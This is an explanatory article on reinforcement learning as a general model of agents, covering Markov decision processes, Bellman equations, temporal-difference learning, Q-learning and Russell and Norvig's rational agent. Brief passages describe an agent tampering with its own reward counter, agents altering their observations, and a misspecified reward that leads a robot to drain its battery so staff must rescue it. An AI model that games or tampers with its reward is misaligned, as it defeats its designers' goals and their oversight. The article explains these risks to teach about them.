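# Reinforcement learning as a general model of artificial agents: Sutton and Barto, Russell and Norvig, and Hutter's AIXI

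## The reinforcement-learning picture of an agent and the case for it

Reinforcement learning is a branch of artificial intelligence that studies systems that learn, by acting and observing what follows, to collect as much of a numerical reward as they can. It also provides a general description of an artificial agent as something that chooses actions, receives information and rewards in return, and tries to maximize its total reward over the long run. The best-known version comes from the field's standard textbook, *Reinforcement Learning* (Sutton and Barto, 2018). Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's AI textbook describes a similar idea, the rational agent, and *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) extends the idea to a mathematically ideal agent called AIXI.

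### A robot that collects cans

*Finite Markov Decision Processes*, the third chapter of Sutton and Barto's book, describes a battery-powered robot that picks up empty soda cans in an office. Its possible *actions* at each step are to search for cans, wait for somebody to bring one, or drive home and recharge.

The *agent* here is the part of the control system that picks among the three options. Everything else is the *environment*, including the robot's own wheels, gripper and battery, because Sutton and Barto count anything the agent cannot change arbitrarily as outside it. By the same rule, a person's muscles and skeleton are part of the environment. The device that counts the cans and computes the score is also outside the agent, even if it sits inside the robot's casing. The score defines the task, so the agent must not be able to set it arbitrarily.

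After each action the agent receives an *observation*, such as a camera picture and a gauge reading, and a *reward*, which is a single number. The robot gets 1 for each can and −3 whenever its battery dies and someone has to rescue it. The *history* is the whole sequence of actions, observations and rewards so far. It grows without end, which makes it a poor thing to base decisions on directly. A *state* is a summary of the history that keeps everything relevant to the future. Sutton and Barto make this exact. Suppose two histories h and h′ have the same summary. Then for every action a and every observation o,

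Pr(next observation is o | h, a) = Pr(next observation is o | h′, a).

A summary that meets this condition has the *Markov property*. If the condition holds for the next observation, it also holds for any longer sequence of actions and observations.

The robot's charge level can serve as the state, because how the battery got low makes no difference to what happens next. An environment whose next state and reward depend only on the present state and action is a *Markov decision process*, or MDP. The chapter uses letters for the robot's quantities. If we replace them with made-up numbers, the whole environment fits in a small table.

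| Battery | Action | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| High | Search | 2 cans on average; the battery stays high with probability 0.8, otherwise drops to low |
| High | Wait | 1 can on average; the battery stays high |
| Low | Search | With probability 0.6, 2 cans on average and the battery stays low; otherwise it dies, the reward is −3, and rescuers recharge it to high |
| Low | Wait | 1 can on average; the battery stays low |
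| Low | Recharge | No cans; the battery goes to high |

A *policy* is a rule that gives the action, or the probability of each action, for every state. The *return* is the total of future rewards. For a robot that never retires a plain sum could be infinite, so the usual definition shrinks later rewards by a *discount factor* γ between 0 and 1:

Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γRₜ₊₂ + γ²Rₜ₊₃ + …

Take γ = 0.9, and a policy of searching when the battery is high and recharging when it is low. Write V for the expected return from each state, which is what the field calls its value. Then

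V(high) = 2 + 0.9 × [0.8 V(high) + 0.2 V(low)]

V(low) = 0 + 0.9 V(high)

and the solution is about 16.9 for high and 15.3 for low. If the robot searches on a low battery instead, the value of the low state falls to about 11.3. If it waits there, the value is 10. So recharging is best, even though it earns nothing on the step itself and waiting earns a can. With γ = 0 the order changes: an agent that counts only the next reward will sit in the corridor on a low battery forever.

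Someone has to choose how much future rewards count, and that choice can decide which of two agents looks better. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter give an example in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). One agent quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 per cycle. Another spends 80 cycles exploring, earning an average of 0.2, and then earns 1.0 per cycle. The first agent leads 90 to 36 after 100 cycles but trails 900 to 936 after 1,000. A fixed discount factor does not remove the problem, since with γ = 0.95 an agent plans only about 20 cycles ahead, and some tasks require planning further ahead.

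Suppose the robot's gauge breaks. The battery behaves as before, but the agent can no longer see its charge and has to infer it. This is a *partially observable MDP*, or POMDP. The latest observation is no longer a state. The agent can instead keep a probability for each hidden condition and update it by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities on new evidence. Say the robot starts on a high charge and searches twice. The battery is now high with probability 0.64 and low with probability 0.28, and with probability 0.08 it died during the second search. If the robot was not rescued, that last case is ruled out, and the probabilities of high and low become roughly 0.70 and 0.30. This pair of probabilities, the *belief state*, has the Markov property again.

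However, the update requires complete knowledge of the environment's internal workings. Sutton and Barto do not recommend it as an approach to artificial intelligence, and they also object that the computation scales badly. They prefer approximate summaries, such as the last few observations and actions, but concede that small errors in one-step prediction can then make long-range predictions very inaccurate, and that there are no useful guarantees.

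### Rewards instead of labels

A robot that had the table above could decide what to do by arithmetic alone. Usually it has no such table and must learn by trial and error what happens when it searches on a low battery.

Reinforcement learning differs in this way from supervised learning, in which a system generalises from examples that a knowledgeable person has labelled with the correct answer. To train the can robot by supervised learning, someone would have to know the right action for every corridor and charge level, and label enough cases to cover the situations the robot meets. Often nobody knows the right actions. Providing a reward requires much less knowledge, since the person who installs the can counter doesn't need to know how to find cans.

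The drawback is that a reward evaluates only the action the agent took and gives no information about the alternatives. The agent therefore has to try actions that look inferior, in case they are not, while still spending most of its time on what already works. Sutton and Barto call this the dilemma of exploration and exploitation, and describe it as unresolved after decades of mathematical work. Rewards also come late. If a battery runs out on the ninth step, the cause may be a decision the agent made on the sixth.

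The phrase "reinforcement learning" names a problem, a class of methods for solving it, and the field that studies both. Sutton and Barto say that failing to distinguish the problem from the methods causes many confusions. Evolutionary search, for example, runs many fixed policies, keeps the ones that earn the most reward, and varies them at random. No individual agent learns during its lifetime, yet the procedure addresses the same problem. So an argument that the problem is general does not favor any particular method, and the failure of a method does not make the problem less general.

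### Why take this as the model of an AI agent

Sutton and Barto favor the approach because it begins with "a complete, interactive, goal-seeking agent". Much machine-learning research produces a sub-skill, such as sorting pictures into categories, without specifying what the skill is for. Much planning research takes a predictive model of the world as given, without explaining where it came from. Researchers who start from the whole agent cannot put off these questions, because perception and planning have to serve a choice that the agent must make now. A complete agent can still be just one part of a robot. In one of Sutton and Barto's examples, the agent only monitors a robot's battery and sends commands to the rest of the robot, which is then its environment.

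In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) cite this wholeness as the reason reinforcement learning is a good candidate for the paradigm of a science of agents. They also point out that researchers in the field have a standard mathematical model of an environment, the MDP or one of its variants, but no clear standard model of an agent. Whatever solves the problem is called the agent, which leaves room for dispute over whether such systems really are agents.

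Hutter adopts this picture because it is general. "Every AI problem can be brought into this form", he writes, although his introduction more carefully says most, if not all, known facets of intelligence. He takes sequence prediction, strategic games, function minimisation and supervised learning, states each in its natural terms, and then constructs an equivalent problem of collecting reward. *Universal Intelligence* illustrates the picture with a guessing game. Someone tosses two 50-cent coins, and the player guesses the number of heads before the coins settle, keeping both if the guess is right. The guess is the action, the fallen coins are the observation, and the reward is a dollar or nothing. With fair coins, the best policy is always to guess "one", which is right half the time, while "none" and "two" are each right a quarter of the time. If the coins turn out to be biased, a good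 agent notices and changes its guess.

Legg and Hutter argue for reward by ruling out other ways of giving an agent its goal. Building a goal into the agent limits it to that one goal. Stating the goal in words assumes that the agent understands language, and even a dog does not understand much of it. This leaves a signal with the simplest possible meaning, a number for how good the present situation is, which is how people train dogs. Another option is to give the agent a target state to reach, but Sutton (2022), in *The Quest for a Common Model of the Intelligent Decision Maker*, objects that this cannot express goals of maintenance, such as keeping an office free of cans, which have no end point.

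Generality of this kind is easy to achieve. *Universal Intelligence* states explicitly that the framework describes only the roles of agent and environment and leaves open how either works. An engineer therefore cannot learn how to build anything from the fact that the framework fits nearly every task. *Finite Markov Decision Processes* proposes that any problem of learning goal-directed behaviour can be reduced to three signals (actions, states and rewards), but acknowledges that this scheme may not represent all such problems usefully.

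A better argument for this picture is that it is precise. Every finite MDP has at least one deterministic optimal policy, which dynamic programming can find. Because the objective is explicit, researchers can also derive an agent's behaviour from it before anyone has built the agent, which appeals to people who worry about future AI. Everitt, Lea and Hutter (2018), in *AGI Safety Literature Review*, note that researchers can only guess at the technology and structure of future systems, and so need conceptual models. One such model is an agent that uses its whole history to choose actions that maximise expected reward. Researchers have extended this model to agents that modify themselves, duplicate themselves or alter their own observations.

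The philosopher and psychiatrist Chandra Sripada gives a derivation of this type in *Reinforcement Learning and the Limits of Moral Responsibility*. If an agent's reward function ranks cheese above grapes, its estimates of value are accurate, and it makes no mistakes, it can only choose the cheese. It may take the grapes by accident or from ignorance, but not knowingly and competently. The argument depends on accurate estimates and the absence of mistakes, but a trained system has inaccurate estimates and does make mistakes. Sutton and Barto also remark that trying to maximise a quantity does not mean ever reaching the maximum. A result derived for the ideal agent is therefore at best a guide to the real one.

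Another argument for this picture is that reinforcement learning resembles animal learning. Sutton and Barto consider it the form of machine learning closest to what humans and other animals do, and many of its core algorithms began as imitations of biological learning. Ideas have also passed from reinforcement learning to biology. In the best-known example, Schultz, Dayan and Montague proposed in 1997 that brief bursts of the neurotransmitter dopamine signal an error in predicted reward, the same quantity that drives many of the algorithms. Sutton says the theory has explained a wide range of puzzling findings. He also argues that psychology, economics, control theory, neuroscience and AI have all converged on one model of the decision maker, though they use different names for its parts. Control engineers, for example, call the agent a controller and its environment a plant.

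These fields do converge, but that is weaker evidence than it looks because they have borrowed from each other for decades. Sutton also built the model from what the fields share, and he lists what this left out, including curiosity and exploration. As Sripada says, whether people are reinforcement learners is an open empirical question.

The last reason is that reinforcement learning works. The case studies in Sutton and Barto's book include the backgammon program TD-Gammon, agents that learned to play Atari video games, and the Go programs AlphaGo and AlphaGo Zero. Sripada adds language models that reason step by step before answering. But in Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Richard Sutton*, Sutton calls reinforcement learning "basic AI" and describes large language models as systems that mimic people. In the board games and video games, the goal came with a ready-made score, which a household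 robot lacks. Sutton and Barto admit that designers often arrive at a reward by trial and error, adjusting it until the behaviour looks right.

### The sufficiency argument

The most ambitious case for the model is a short deduction, which Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, set out in their opening paragraph. It has two premises:

1. Intelligence is the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world. This is a definition by John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI.
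2. Any goal amounts to maximising the expected sum of a received reward. This is Sutton's *reward hypothesis*.

If both hold, then solving the reinforcement-learning problem is sufficient for building an intelligent machine. Bowling and colleagues add in a footnote that it may also be necessary, because a system able to achieve every goal would have to maximise expected reward, at least implicitly.

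McCarthy would not have put much weight on the first premise. In *What Is Artificial Intelligence?*, McCarthy (2007) answers "Not yet" to the question of whether there is a solid definition of intelligence that does not refer to human intelligence. The definition also takes the notion of a goal for granted, which leaves it unclear whether a thermostat, for example, is trying to achieve one. Sutton replies, in an essay that Andy Matuschak summarises in *Rich Sutton*, that having a goal depends on the observer, and that a system has one when that is a useful way to understand its behaviour. This saves the definition but makes intelligence depend partly on how somebody chooses to look at a machine. The second premise is more definite and therefore easier to attack. Bowling and colleagues work out what a set of preferences must be like for it to hold, without affirming or refuting it outright.

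Even if both premises are true, the conclusion describes the problem without giving a method for solving it. For an environment whose probabilities the designer already knows, Hutter defines the reward-maximising agent in a single line and considers the problem formally solved, but nobody can compute that line for a task of realistic size. The argument also does not show that advanced AI must be an agent of this kind. Everitt and colleagues report the view of Eric Drexler, a longtime writer on advanced technology, that a research process made up of specialised AI tools could reach superhuman intelligence without containing any goal-pursuing agent.

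### Three claims

Advocates of the model tend to assert three things together, and each could be false while the others are true.

The claim about form is that one can describe any goal-directed interaction as an agent and an environment exchanging actions, observations and rewards. Hutter's conversions support this claim. It is harder to defend when the agent and environment are not clearly separate, as with a robot that is part of the world it acts on.

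The claim about goals is the reward hypothesis, which holds that for every goal there is some reward such that collecting as much of it as possible amounts to achieving the goal. The can robot's goal easily fits this hypothesis. A single goal that no reward could capture would refute it, but the agent and its environment would still exchange signals, with something other than a reward defining success.

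The claim about construction is that training a system on reward produces a capable agent. David Silver and colleagues hold a strong, related thesis that intelligence and all its abilities can be understood as serving the maximisation of reward. Bowling and colleagues carefully distinguish that thesis from the reward hypothesis. Evidence that training will succeed has to come from the systems people have trained, not from a proof that a task fits the form or that a goal can be expressed as a reward.

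## From trial-and-error learning to Sutton and Barto's textbook, 1911 to 2018

The idea of an agent that acts for reward came from two older lines of work. Psychologists who studied animals contributed the concept of trial-and-error learning, and control engineers contributed the mathematics of choosing actions in sequence. From the 1950s to the 1980s, the two groups worked on closely related problems with little contact.

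### Learning by trial and error

In 1911 the psychologist Edward Thorndike stated the law of effect. When an animal makes several responses to the same situation, the ones that bring satisfaction become more firmly connected with that situation, so the animal is more likely to make them again. Discomfort weakens the connection, and stronger satisfaction or discomfort produces a larger change. Sutton and Barto trace the idea of trial-and-error learning back to the 1850s, when Alexander Bain wrote of "groping and experiment", but they think Thorndike may have been the first to state it concisely as a principle of learning.

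Researchers soon tried to build the law into machines. In a 1948 report Alan Turing described a "pleasure-pain system". When the machine had no settled action for a configuration, it would pick one at random and record it tentatively. A pain signal would cancel all the tentative entries, and a pleasure signal would make them permanent. In the early 1960s Donald Michie described a tic-tac-toe player made of matchboxes, one for each position in the game. Each box held beads whose colours stood for the possible moves. The operator chose each move by drawing a bead at random from the box for the current position. After the game, the operator added beads to the boxes used or removed some, depending on the result.

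With the matchboxes, even a bad move earned beads if the game ended well. Marvin Minsky, who had built a trial-and-error learning machine for his 1954 dissertation, named this difficulty the *credit-assignment problem* in 1961. Many decisions may have contributed to a success, and a learner has to distribute the credit among them. Sutton and Barto say that all the methods in their book are, in a sense, attempts to solve this problem.

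Arthur Samuel's 1959 checkers program contained a partial solution, which Sutton (1988) later turned into a general method in *Learning to Predict by the Methods of Temporal Differences*. The program scored every position and used the difference between the scores of each two successive positions to correct the earlier score. It could therefore learn during a game, before anybody had won.

Little work of this kind followed in the 1960s and 1970s. Sutton and Barto attribute this partly to researchers confusing reinforcement learning with supervised learning. Several pioneers of neural networks wrote about rewards and punishments, but the systems they studied learned from labelled examples. Harry Klopf objected in the 1970s that learning research had lost sight of the drive to get some result from the environment. His ideas led Sutton and Barto to see that reinforcement learning and supervised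 learning differ, and they dedicated their book to him.

### Bellman's equation

Control engineers in the 1950s wanted to design controllers that would minimise or maximise some measure of a system's behaviour over time. They usually assumed that they knew exactly how the system worked. Richard Bellman's approach depends on a simple property of the return, which is that the discounted total from now on equals the next reward plus the discounted total from the next step:

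Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γGₜ₊₁

Suppose an agent follows a policy π that picks action a in state s with probability π(a | s). Write p(s′, r | s, a) for the probability that the next state is s′ and the reward is r, given state s and action a. Averaging over everything that can happen next gives the *Bellman equation* for the value of a state under that policy:

vπ(s) = Σ π(a | s) p(s′, r | s, a) [r + γvπ(s′)]

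The sum runs over all actions, next states and rewards. Each state has one such equation, and only one set of values satisfies them all. The equations that gave the can robot's V(high) and V(low) were Bellman equations for a policy with one fixed action in each state.

For the best possible behaviour, a maximum over actions replaces the average:

v∗(s) = maxₐ Σ p(s′, r | s, a) [r + γv∗(s′)]

This is the *Bellman optimality equation*. An agent that knows v∗ can act optimally by looking one step ahead, because v∗(s′) already accounts for everything that may follow.

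A grid in *Finite Markov Decision Processes* illustrates the difference between reward and value. Any move from one special cell gives a reward of 10 and puts the agent four cells further down, while bumping into the edge gives a reward of −1. For an agent that moves at random with γ = 0.9, the special cell has a value of only 8.8, less than its immediate reward, because the agent lands near an edge and is likely to bump into it. The optimal policy goes straight back up and collects 10 every five steps, which raises the cell's value to 10/(1 − 0.9⁵), or about 24.4.

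### The best policy for the can robot

The maximum makes the equations nonlinear, but the can robot has just two of them. Keep the table of made-up numbers and improve the battery a little, so that a search that starts on a high charge leaves it high with probability 0.9 instead of 0.8. As before, searching brings 2 cans on average, waiting brings 1, and a rescue costs 3. A search on a low battery leaves the charge low with probability 0.6 and otherwise ends in a rescue, so its average immediate reward is 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 3 = 0. The equations are

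v∗(high) = the larger of

- 2 + γ[0.9v∗(high) + 0.1v∗(low)] for searching
- 1 + γv∗(high) for waiting

v∗(low) = the largest of

- γ[0.4v∗(high) + 0.6v∗(low)] for searching
- 1 + γv∗(low) for waiting
- γv∗(high) for recharging

*Dynamic programming*, the family of methods that Bellman developed for such equations, can solve them by successive approximation. The calculation starts with a guess of zero for both values, puts it into the right-hand sides, and then repeatedly puts the results back in. With γ = 0.9, the first round gives 2 for high and 1 for low, and the second gives 3.71 and 1.9. In both rounds the best action on a low battery is to wait. In the third round recharging is better, at 3.34 against 2.71 for waiting, because the high state is now valuable enough to make up for a step without cans. The values eventually settle at about 18.35 for high and 16.51 for low.

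The table below gives the result for two discount factors. The last three columns show the expected return from taking each action once when the battery is low and acting optimally afterwards.

| γ | Value of high | Low: search | Low: wait | Low: recharge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 18.35 | 15.52 | 15.86 | **16.51** |
| 0.5 | 3.82 | 1.36 | **2.00** | 1.91 |

At a discount factor of 0.5, the robot waits, and since waiting leaves the battery low, it never searches again. It switches to recharging when γ rises above 1/1.9, or about 0.53. Searching on a low battery is not the best choice at any discount factor, because it earns an average reward of zero, the same as recharging, and can leave the robot worse off.

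The office and the battery are identical in both rows, so only the discount factor determines whether the robot keeps working. The more impatient agent collects fewer cans per step on average. A robot that recharges can search ten times, on average, before its battery drops, and then spends one step recharging. It therefore collects about 20 cans in 11 steps, or 1.8 per step, against 1 for waiting. Sutton and Barto call discounting "arguably inappropriate" for choosing actions once an agent has to approximate its values, and they offer average reward per step as an alternative.

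This kind of calculation can solve few real problems because it requires accurate knowledge of the environment's probabilities, enough computing power to finish, and states with the Markov property. In backgammon, the probabilities are known and the states have the Markov property, but there are about 10²⁰ states. *Finite Markov Decision Processes* estimates that solving the game's Bellman equation would take thousands of years on the fastest computers of the day. In general, the work grows exponentially with the number of variables that describe the state, a difficulty Bellman called the curse of dimensionality.

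### Temporal-difference learning

Sutton and Barto suggest that work on dynamic programming and work on learning stayed separate for so long partly because dynamic programming did not look like learning. In its simplest form, it computes backwards in time and needs a complete model, whereas an animal or a robot has to learn forwards, one step at a time.

Samuel's way of correcting one score by the next turned out to be the missing link. Sutton explains the idea with a weather forecaster who predicts each day whether it will rain on Saturday. Suppose the forecast is 50% on Monday and 75% on Tuesday. The conventional approach waits until Saturday and then compares both forecasts with the weather. *Temporal-difference learning* immediately raises the prediction for days like Monday, because Tuesday's forecast draws on later information. In the simplest version, V is the agent's current estimate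 of each state's value, and after every step the agent makes the update

V(Sₜ) ← V(Sₜ) + α[Rₜ₊₁ + γV(Sₜ₊₁) − V(Sₜ)]

The quantity in brackets is the *temporal-difference error*. It is the difference between the old estimate and a better one, which combines the reward just received with the estimated value of the next state. The step size α, a number between 0 and 1, sets how far the old estimate moves.

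Sutton and Barto give the example of a drive home from the office. As the driver leaves the highway, she expects to be home in 15 minutes. Ten minutes later she is stuck behind a truck and expects the rest of the drive to take 10 more. With elapsed minutes as the reward and no discounting, the error is 10 + 10 − 15 = 5 minutes. With α = 0.5, the estimate for leaving the highway rises from 15 to 17.5 while she is still behind the truck. A method that waits for the outcome can't update the estimate until she is home. The drive from the highway exit takes 23 minutes, so the error is 8 minutes and that method would raise the estimate to 19.

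Sutton uses a board game to explain why a method might correct one guess by another even when the real outcome will soon be available. Suppose a player knows that a certain position leads to a loss 90% of the time. She reaches a new position, moves from there into the bad one, and wins anyway. A method that learns only from outcomes associates the new position with winning, while the temporal-difference method rates it as poor because it led to a position with a bad record. The temporal-difference rating is usually the better conclusion, but it relies on the Markov property, which here means that the bad position's record applies however the player got there. If the new position carries some hidden advantage into the bad one, the win is evidence of that advantage, and the temporal-difference method underrates the new position.

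Sutton and Barto also compared the two approaches on a random walk along five states, with a reward of 1 for leaving at the right end. Averaged over 100 runs, the temporal-difference estimates were consistently closer to the true values. Mathematicians have proved that the method converges to the true values for a fixed policy, given a suitable step size. As of 2018, nobody had proved that it is faster in general than waiting for outcomes.

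### Q-learning

Chris Watkins, then an unsuccessful graduate student working at an industrial laboratory in England, connected this work to Bellman's. He tells the story in *Turing Award 2025*, a web page congratulating Sutton and Barto on the prize. At a workshop in 1987, Watkins interrupted a dull talk to ask whether the speaker had worked on animal learning. Sutton liked the question and gave him some papers, including one from 1983 in which Barto, Sutton and Charles Anderson described a program that learned to balance a pole on a moving cart. Watkins read it repeatedly on the flight home and felt sure that some theory must explain why the algorithm worked. In his company's small, outdated library, he found a 1962 book on dynamic programming by Bellman and Stuart Dreyfus.

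The book assumed that the whole MDP was known. Watkins asked what would happen if a small animal lived inside one, saw a single state at a time, and had no idea of the structure. In *PhD Thesis*, the page for his 1989 dissertation, Watkins describes reinforcement learning as learning to control an MDP by incremental dynamic programming. The simplest of his algorithms, *Q-learning*, keeps a number Q(s, a) for every action in every state, an estimate of the return from taking that action and behaving optimally afterwards. The update is

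Q(Sₜ, Aₜ) ← Q(Sₜ, Aₜ) + α[Rₜ₊₁ + γ maxₐ Q(Sₜ₊₁, a) − Q(Sₜ, Aₜ)]

Suppose the can robot's current estimates are 10 for recharging on a low battery, 15 for searching on a high one and 12 for waiting on a high one. It recharges, receives a reward of 0, and finds its battery high. With γ = 0.9 and the larger of the two high-battery estimates, the updated value of recharging would be 0 + 0.9 × 15 = 13.5, which is 3.5 above the old estimate. With α = 0.1, the estimate moves a tenth of the way, to 10.35. The robot used no probabilities from the table to make this update. Once its estimates are accurate, it can choose the action with the highest estimate in its current state, without predicting what will happen next.

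Watkins and Dayan (1992), in *Q-Learning*, proved that Q-learning converges to the optimal values. Peter Dayan, then a graduate student in Edinburgh, had pointed out that the proof sketched in Watkins's thesis did not establish convergence with probability 1. The theorem requires the agent to keep trying every action in every state, and the step sizes to shrink at a suitable rate. It covers only the long run and agents that keep a separate entry for each state and action, so it does not guarantee convergence in an environment the size of backgammon.

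The agent can satisfy the first condition by occasionally choosing at random. Sutton and Barto tested this on 2,000 artificial problems, each with ten actions and a single state. An agent that always took the action with the highest estimate earned an average reward of about 1 per step, out of a possible 1.55, and found the best action in only a third of the problems. In the others, its first tries of the best action had produced low rewards, and it never tried that action again. An agent that chose at random 10% of the time usually found the best action, but could never take it on more than 91% of steps.

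Random actions also reduce the agent's reward in a grid with a cliff along one side, where each step earns a reward of −1 and a fall earns −100. Q-learning finds the shortest route, which runs along the edge, and the agent's occasional random moves take it over the cliff. A related method called Sarsa replaces the maximum in the update with the value of the action the agent takes next. It learns a longer route away from the edge and collects more reward during training, although Q-learning finds the better policy. Watkins, who uses a 500-by-500 grid to show students how erratic Q-learning can be, calls reinforcement learning "half an algorithm" because the agent still needs a good way to decide when to explore.

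### Three signals

In 1992 Sutton described the appeal of reinforcement learning as "the whole AI problem in a microcosm". Sutton and Barto's textbook followed in 1998, with a second edition about twice as long in 2018. The second edition describes the interaction between agent and environment as a sequence, or *trajectory*:

S₀, A₀, R₁, S₁, A₁, R₂, S₂, A₂, R₃, …

The agent receives a state S₀ and chooses an action A₀. The environment returns a reward R₁ and a new state S₁, and the cycle repeats. The reward for A₀ is numbered R₁ because the environment produces it together with the next state. In a finite MDP, the environment is completely described by the function p(s′, r | s, a), which Sutton and Barto call the *dynamics*. It gives the probability of next state s′ and reward r when the agent takes action a in state s. For the can robot, p(high, −3 | low, search) = 0.4. Summing p over the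 rewards gives the probability of each next state, and averaging the rewards, weighted by their probabilities, gives the expected reward. The first edition recorded only the expected rewards. These are enough for dynamic programming, which works with averages, but they don't fully describe the particular rewards that a learning agent receives.

*Finite Markov Decision Processes* reduces every problem of learning goal-directed behaviour to three signals: actions, which are the agent's choices; states, which are the basis for those choices; and rewards, which define the goal. Actions and states can be almost anything, and a step need not be a fixed interval of time. An action can be a voltage on a motor, a decision to go to graduate school, or a choice of what to think about. In one example, the agent runs a bioreactor, a vat of bacteria that makes a useful chemical. Each action sets a target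 temperature and a stirring rate, and each state is a list of sensor readings together with symbols for the ingredients. The reward is always a single number, in this case the rate at which the chemical accumulates.

This reduction relies on the claim about form and on the reward hypothesis, which Sutton put forward in 2004. In one exercise, Sutton and Barto ask readers to look for clear exceptions. They also say that choosing good states and actions is "at present more art than science". A problem can fit the three signals perfectly and still be hopeless if its states are poorly chosen. For example, the bioreactor agent can learn little if its readings leave out the one temperature that matters.

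### Where the agent ends

Sutton and Barto treat anything the agent cannot change arbitrarily as part of its environment. By this rule, the can-collecting robot's motors and sensors are outside the agent, though in ordinary speech the whole robot is the agent. The agent can issue the command to search at any time, but it cannot make the wheels turn if a motor jams.

The rule is about control, so the agent may still know a great deal about its environment, including exactly how its actions and the resulting states determine its reward. Full knowledge doesn't make the task easy, just as people can understand perfectly how a Rubik's cube works and still fail to solve it.

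The rule is already true of the robot's motors, but the designer has to make it true of the reward computation, which is outside the agent because it defines the task. Nothing in the mathematics stops a robot's gripper from reaching the device that counts its cans, and an agent that could alter its reward this way would no longer fit the model as Sutton and Barto describe it.

The boundary between agent and environment can also move with the task. *Finite Markov Decision Processes* uses driving as an example. The actions might be movements of the steering wheel and pedals. They could also be defined further out, as the turning force on the tires, or further in, as the muscle twitches that move the driver's limbs. At a higher level, the action might be a choice of destination. Sutton and Barto ask, again as an exercise, whether there is any fundamental reason to prefer one of these. In practice,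 they say, choosing the states, actions and rewards fixes the boundary. A complicated robot may contain several agents with different boundaries, and a high-level agent's decisions then form part of the state that a lower-level agent faces.

The rule is less independent of the designer's choices than it first appears, because what an agent can change arbitrarily depends on what the designer counts as its actions. The chapter's summary describes everything within the agent as known and controllable, yet the can robot's agent cannot freely change its own learning rule, its step size or the processor it runs on. Read strictly, the boundary rule would put these in the environment too and leave the agent as little more than the act of choosing. Sutton and Barto do not read it that strictly, since they count the learner as part of the agent. This looseness does little harm to an engineer with one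 robot and one task, but it is a problem for someone who wants to use the boundary to define what an agent is.

### Reward what you want

*Finite Markov Decision Processes* advises designers to use the reward to specify what the agent should achieve, not to give it hints about how to achieve it. A chess program should receive a reward for winning and nothing for taking pieces or controlling the center, because it might otherwise find a way to take pieces while losing the game. Designers should put such hints in the agent's initial policy or its initial estimates of value. Experience can correct a wrong estimate, but a reward for the wrong thing permanently changes the task.

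A reward can match the designer's goal and still produce the wrong behavior. Suppose a robot in a maze receives 1 for escaping and 0 on every other step, without discounting. Every escape then has a return of 1, whether it takes ten steps or ten thousand, so the robot has no reason to speed up. A reward of −1 for each step before the escape solves this. But if the designer then adds 2 to every reward, the robot receives 1 for each step in the maze, and its best policy is never to leave. In a discounted task that never ends, adding 2 to every reward would not affect the best policy, because it would raise the value of every state by 2/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor, and leave their order unchanged.

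The penalty for rescuing the can robot works in a similar way. With γ = 0.9 and a penalty of 3, the robot should recharge when its battery is low. With no penalty, the reward counts only cans, and searching becomes the best action, worth about 17.2 against 16.8 for recharging. A rescue ends with a full battery, so the optimal policy is to keep searching until the battery runs out and the office staff have to rescue the robot, which the designer never asked for. Any penalty above about 0.52 prevents this.

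In a later chapter Sutton and Barto report experiments that complicate their advice to reward only the final goal. Researchers defined a space of possible rewards, trained agents on them, and scored each agent by how well it achieved the designer's real goal. The best reward was not always the goal itself, because an agent with little time, information or computing power sometimes gets closer to the goal by pursuing something else. Animals, for example, cannot measure how nutritious most foods are, so they evolved to seek certain tastes, which served their ancestors well but can mislead them in a different environment. Rewarding only the final goal is therefore safest when the agent is capable of finding its way there, while a weaker agent may need a substitute reward and someone to check that it still leads to the goal.

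Rare rewards are a related difficulty. A robot rewarded only for leaving a large maze may wander for a very long time before it has anything to learn from. Sutton and Barto suggest shaping, a technique from animal training in which the trainer starts with an easy task and moves step by step toward the real one. The early rewards disappear as the agent improves, unlike a permanent bonus for subgoals.

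### Observations and constructed state

For most of the book the agent simply receives its state. The first chapter assumes that some preprocessing system, nominally part of the environment, produces the state signal, and sets aside the question of how. Sutton and Barto say they did this to concentrate on decisions, and not because they consider the question unimportant. They return to it in the final chapter, where the environment sends only observations:

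A₀, O₁, A₁, O₂, A₂, O₃, …

There are no explicit states or rewards in this sequence. The reward is a known function of the observation, so the three signals have become two, and the agent has to build the state for itself. The entire history would meet the formal definition of a state, since it leaves nothing out. It would also be useless, because no history ever occurs twice, and an agent with a table could never apply what it had learned in one state to a second visit. The agent needs a compact summary that it can revise at every step:

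Sₜ₊₁ = u(Sₜ, Aₜ, Oₜ₊₁)

Here u is the *state-update function*. When the can robot's gauge breaks, u can be the Bayesian update of the robot's belief state. This update requires a model of conditions the agent never sees.

An alternative, *predictive state representations*, defines the state by predictions about things the agent can observe. Suppose the battery is high with probability 0.7. A search that starts on a high charge never depletes the battery, and one that starts on a low charge leaves it running with probability 0.6, so the chance of getting through the next search without a rescue is 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.88. Each probability of a high charge gives a different chance of getting through, so an agent that tracks the 0.88 has the same information as one that tracks the 0.7. It can also check its prediction against what happens, without learning the true charge. More complicated environments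 need more such predictions, each about a sequence of future actions and observations.

This treatment also changes the boundary between agent and environment. The preprocessing that the first chapter assigned to the environment becomes, in the last chapter, "a central part of any agent architecture" that copes with incomplete observations. The can robot's hardware could be the same in both cases, but the agent now includes a large share of the work, since a poor summary of the history can make any method for choosing actions fail.

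In 2018, Sutton and Barto considered it an open question how an agent should find a good summary. They suggested that the agent make many predictions at once and keep the features that help with several of them, because features useful for some predictions may be useful for others. They saw this task as a form of representation learning, a problem that dates from the 1950s, and were not convinced that deep neural networks had solved it generally and efficiently. They wrote that there might be no solution, but thought it equally likely that it was too early to find one.

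## Russell and Norvig's rational agent, 1995 to 2020

In *Intelligent Agents*, the second chapter of their textbook *Artificial Intelligence*, Russell and Norvig (1995) start with an agent that has only observations to work from, a case Sutton and Barto leave to their last chapter. The chapter defines an agent as anything that can be viewed as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through effectors, which later editions call actuators. A robot has cameras and motors, while a program may have only keystrokes as input and text as output. The definition mentions neither reward nor learning, which enter the book later as features of some agents.

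### Agent functions and agent programs

A *percept* is what the agent receives at one instant, and the percept sequence is everything it has received so far. An agent's choice can depend on the whole sequence but not on anything it has not perceived. The *agent function*, which lists the action the agent takes after every possible sequence, therefore describes its behaviour completely.

The book's standard example is a vacuum cleaner in a world of two squares, A and B. The agent perceives which square it is on and whether that square is dirty, so there are four possible percepts. One simple agent function is to suck if the square is dirty and otherwise move to the other square.

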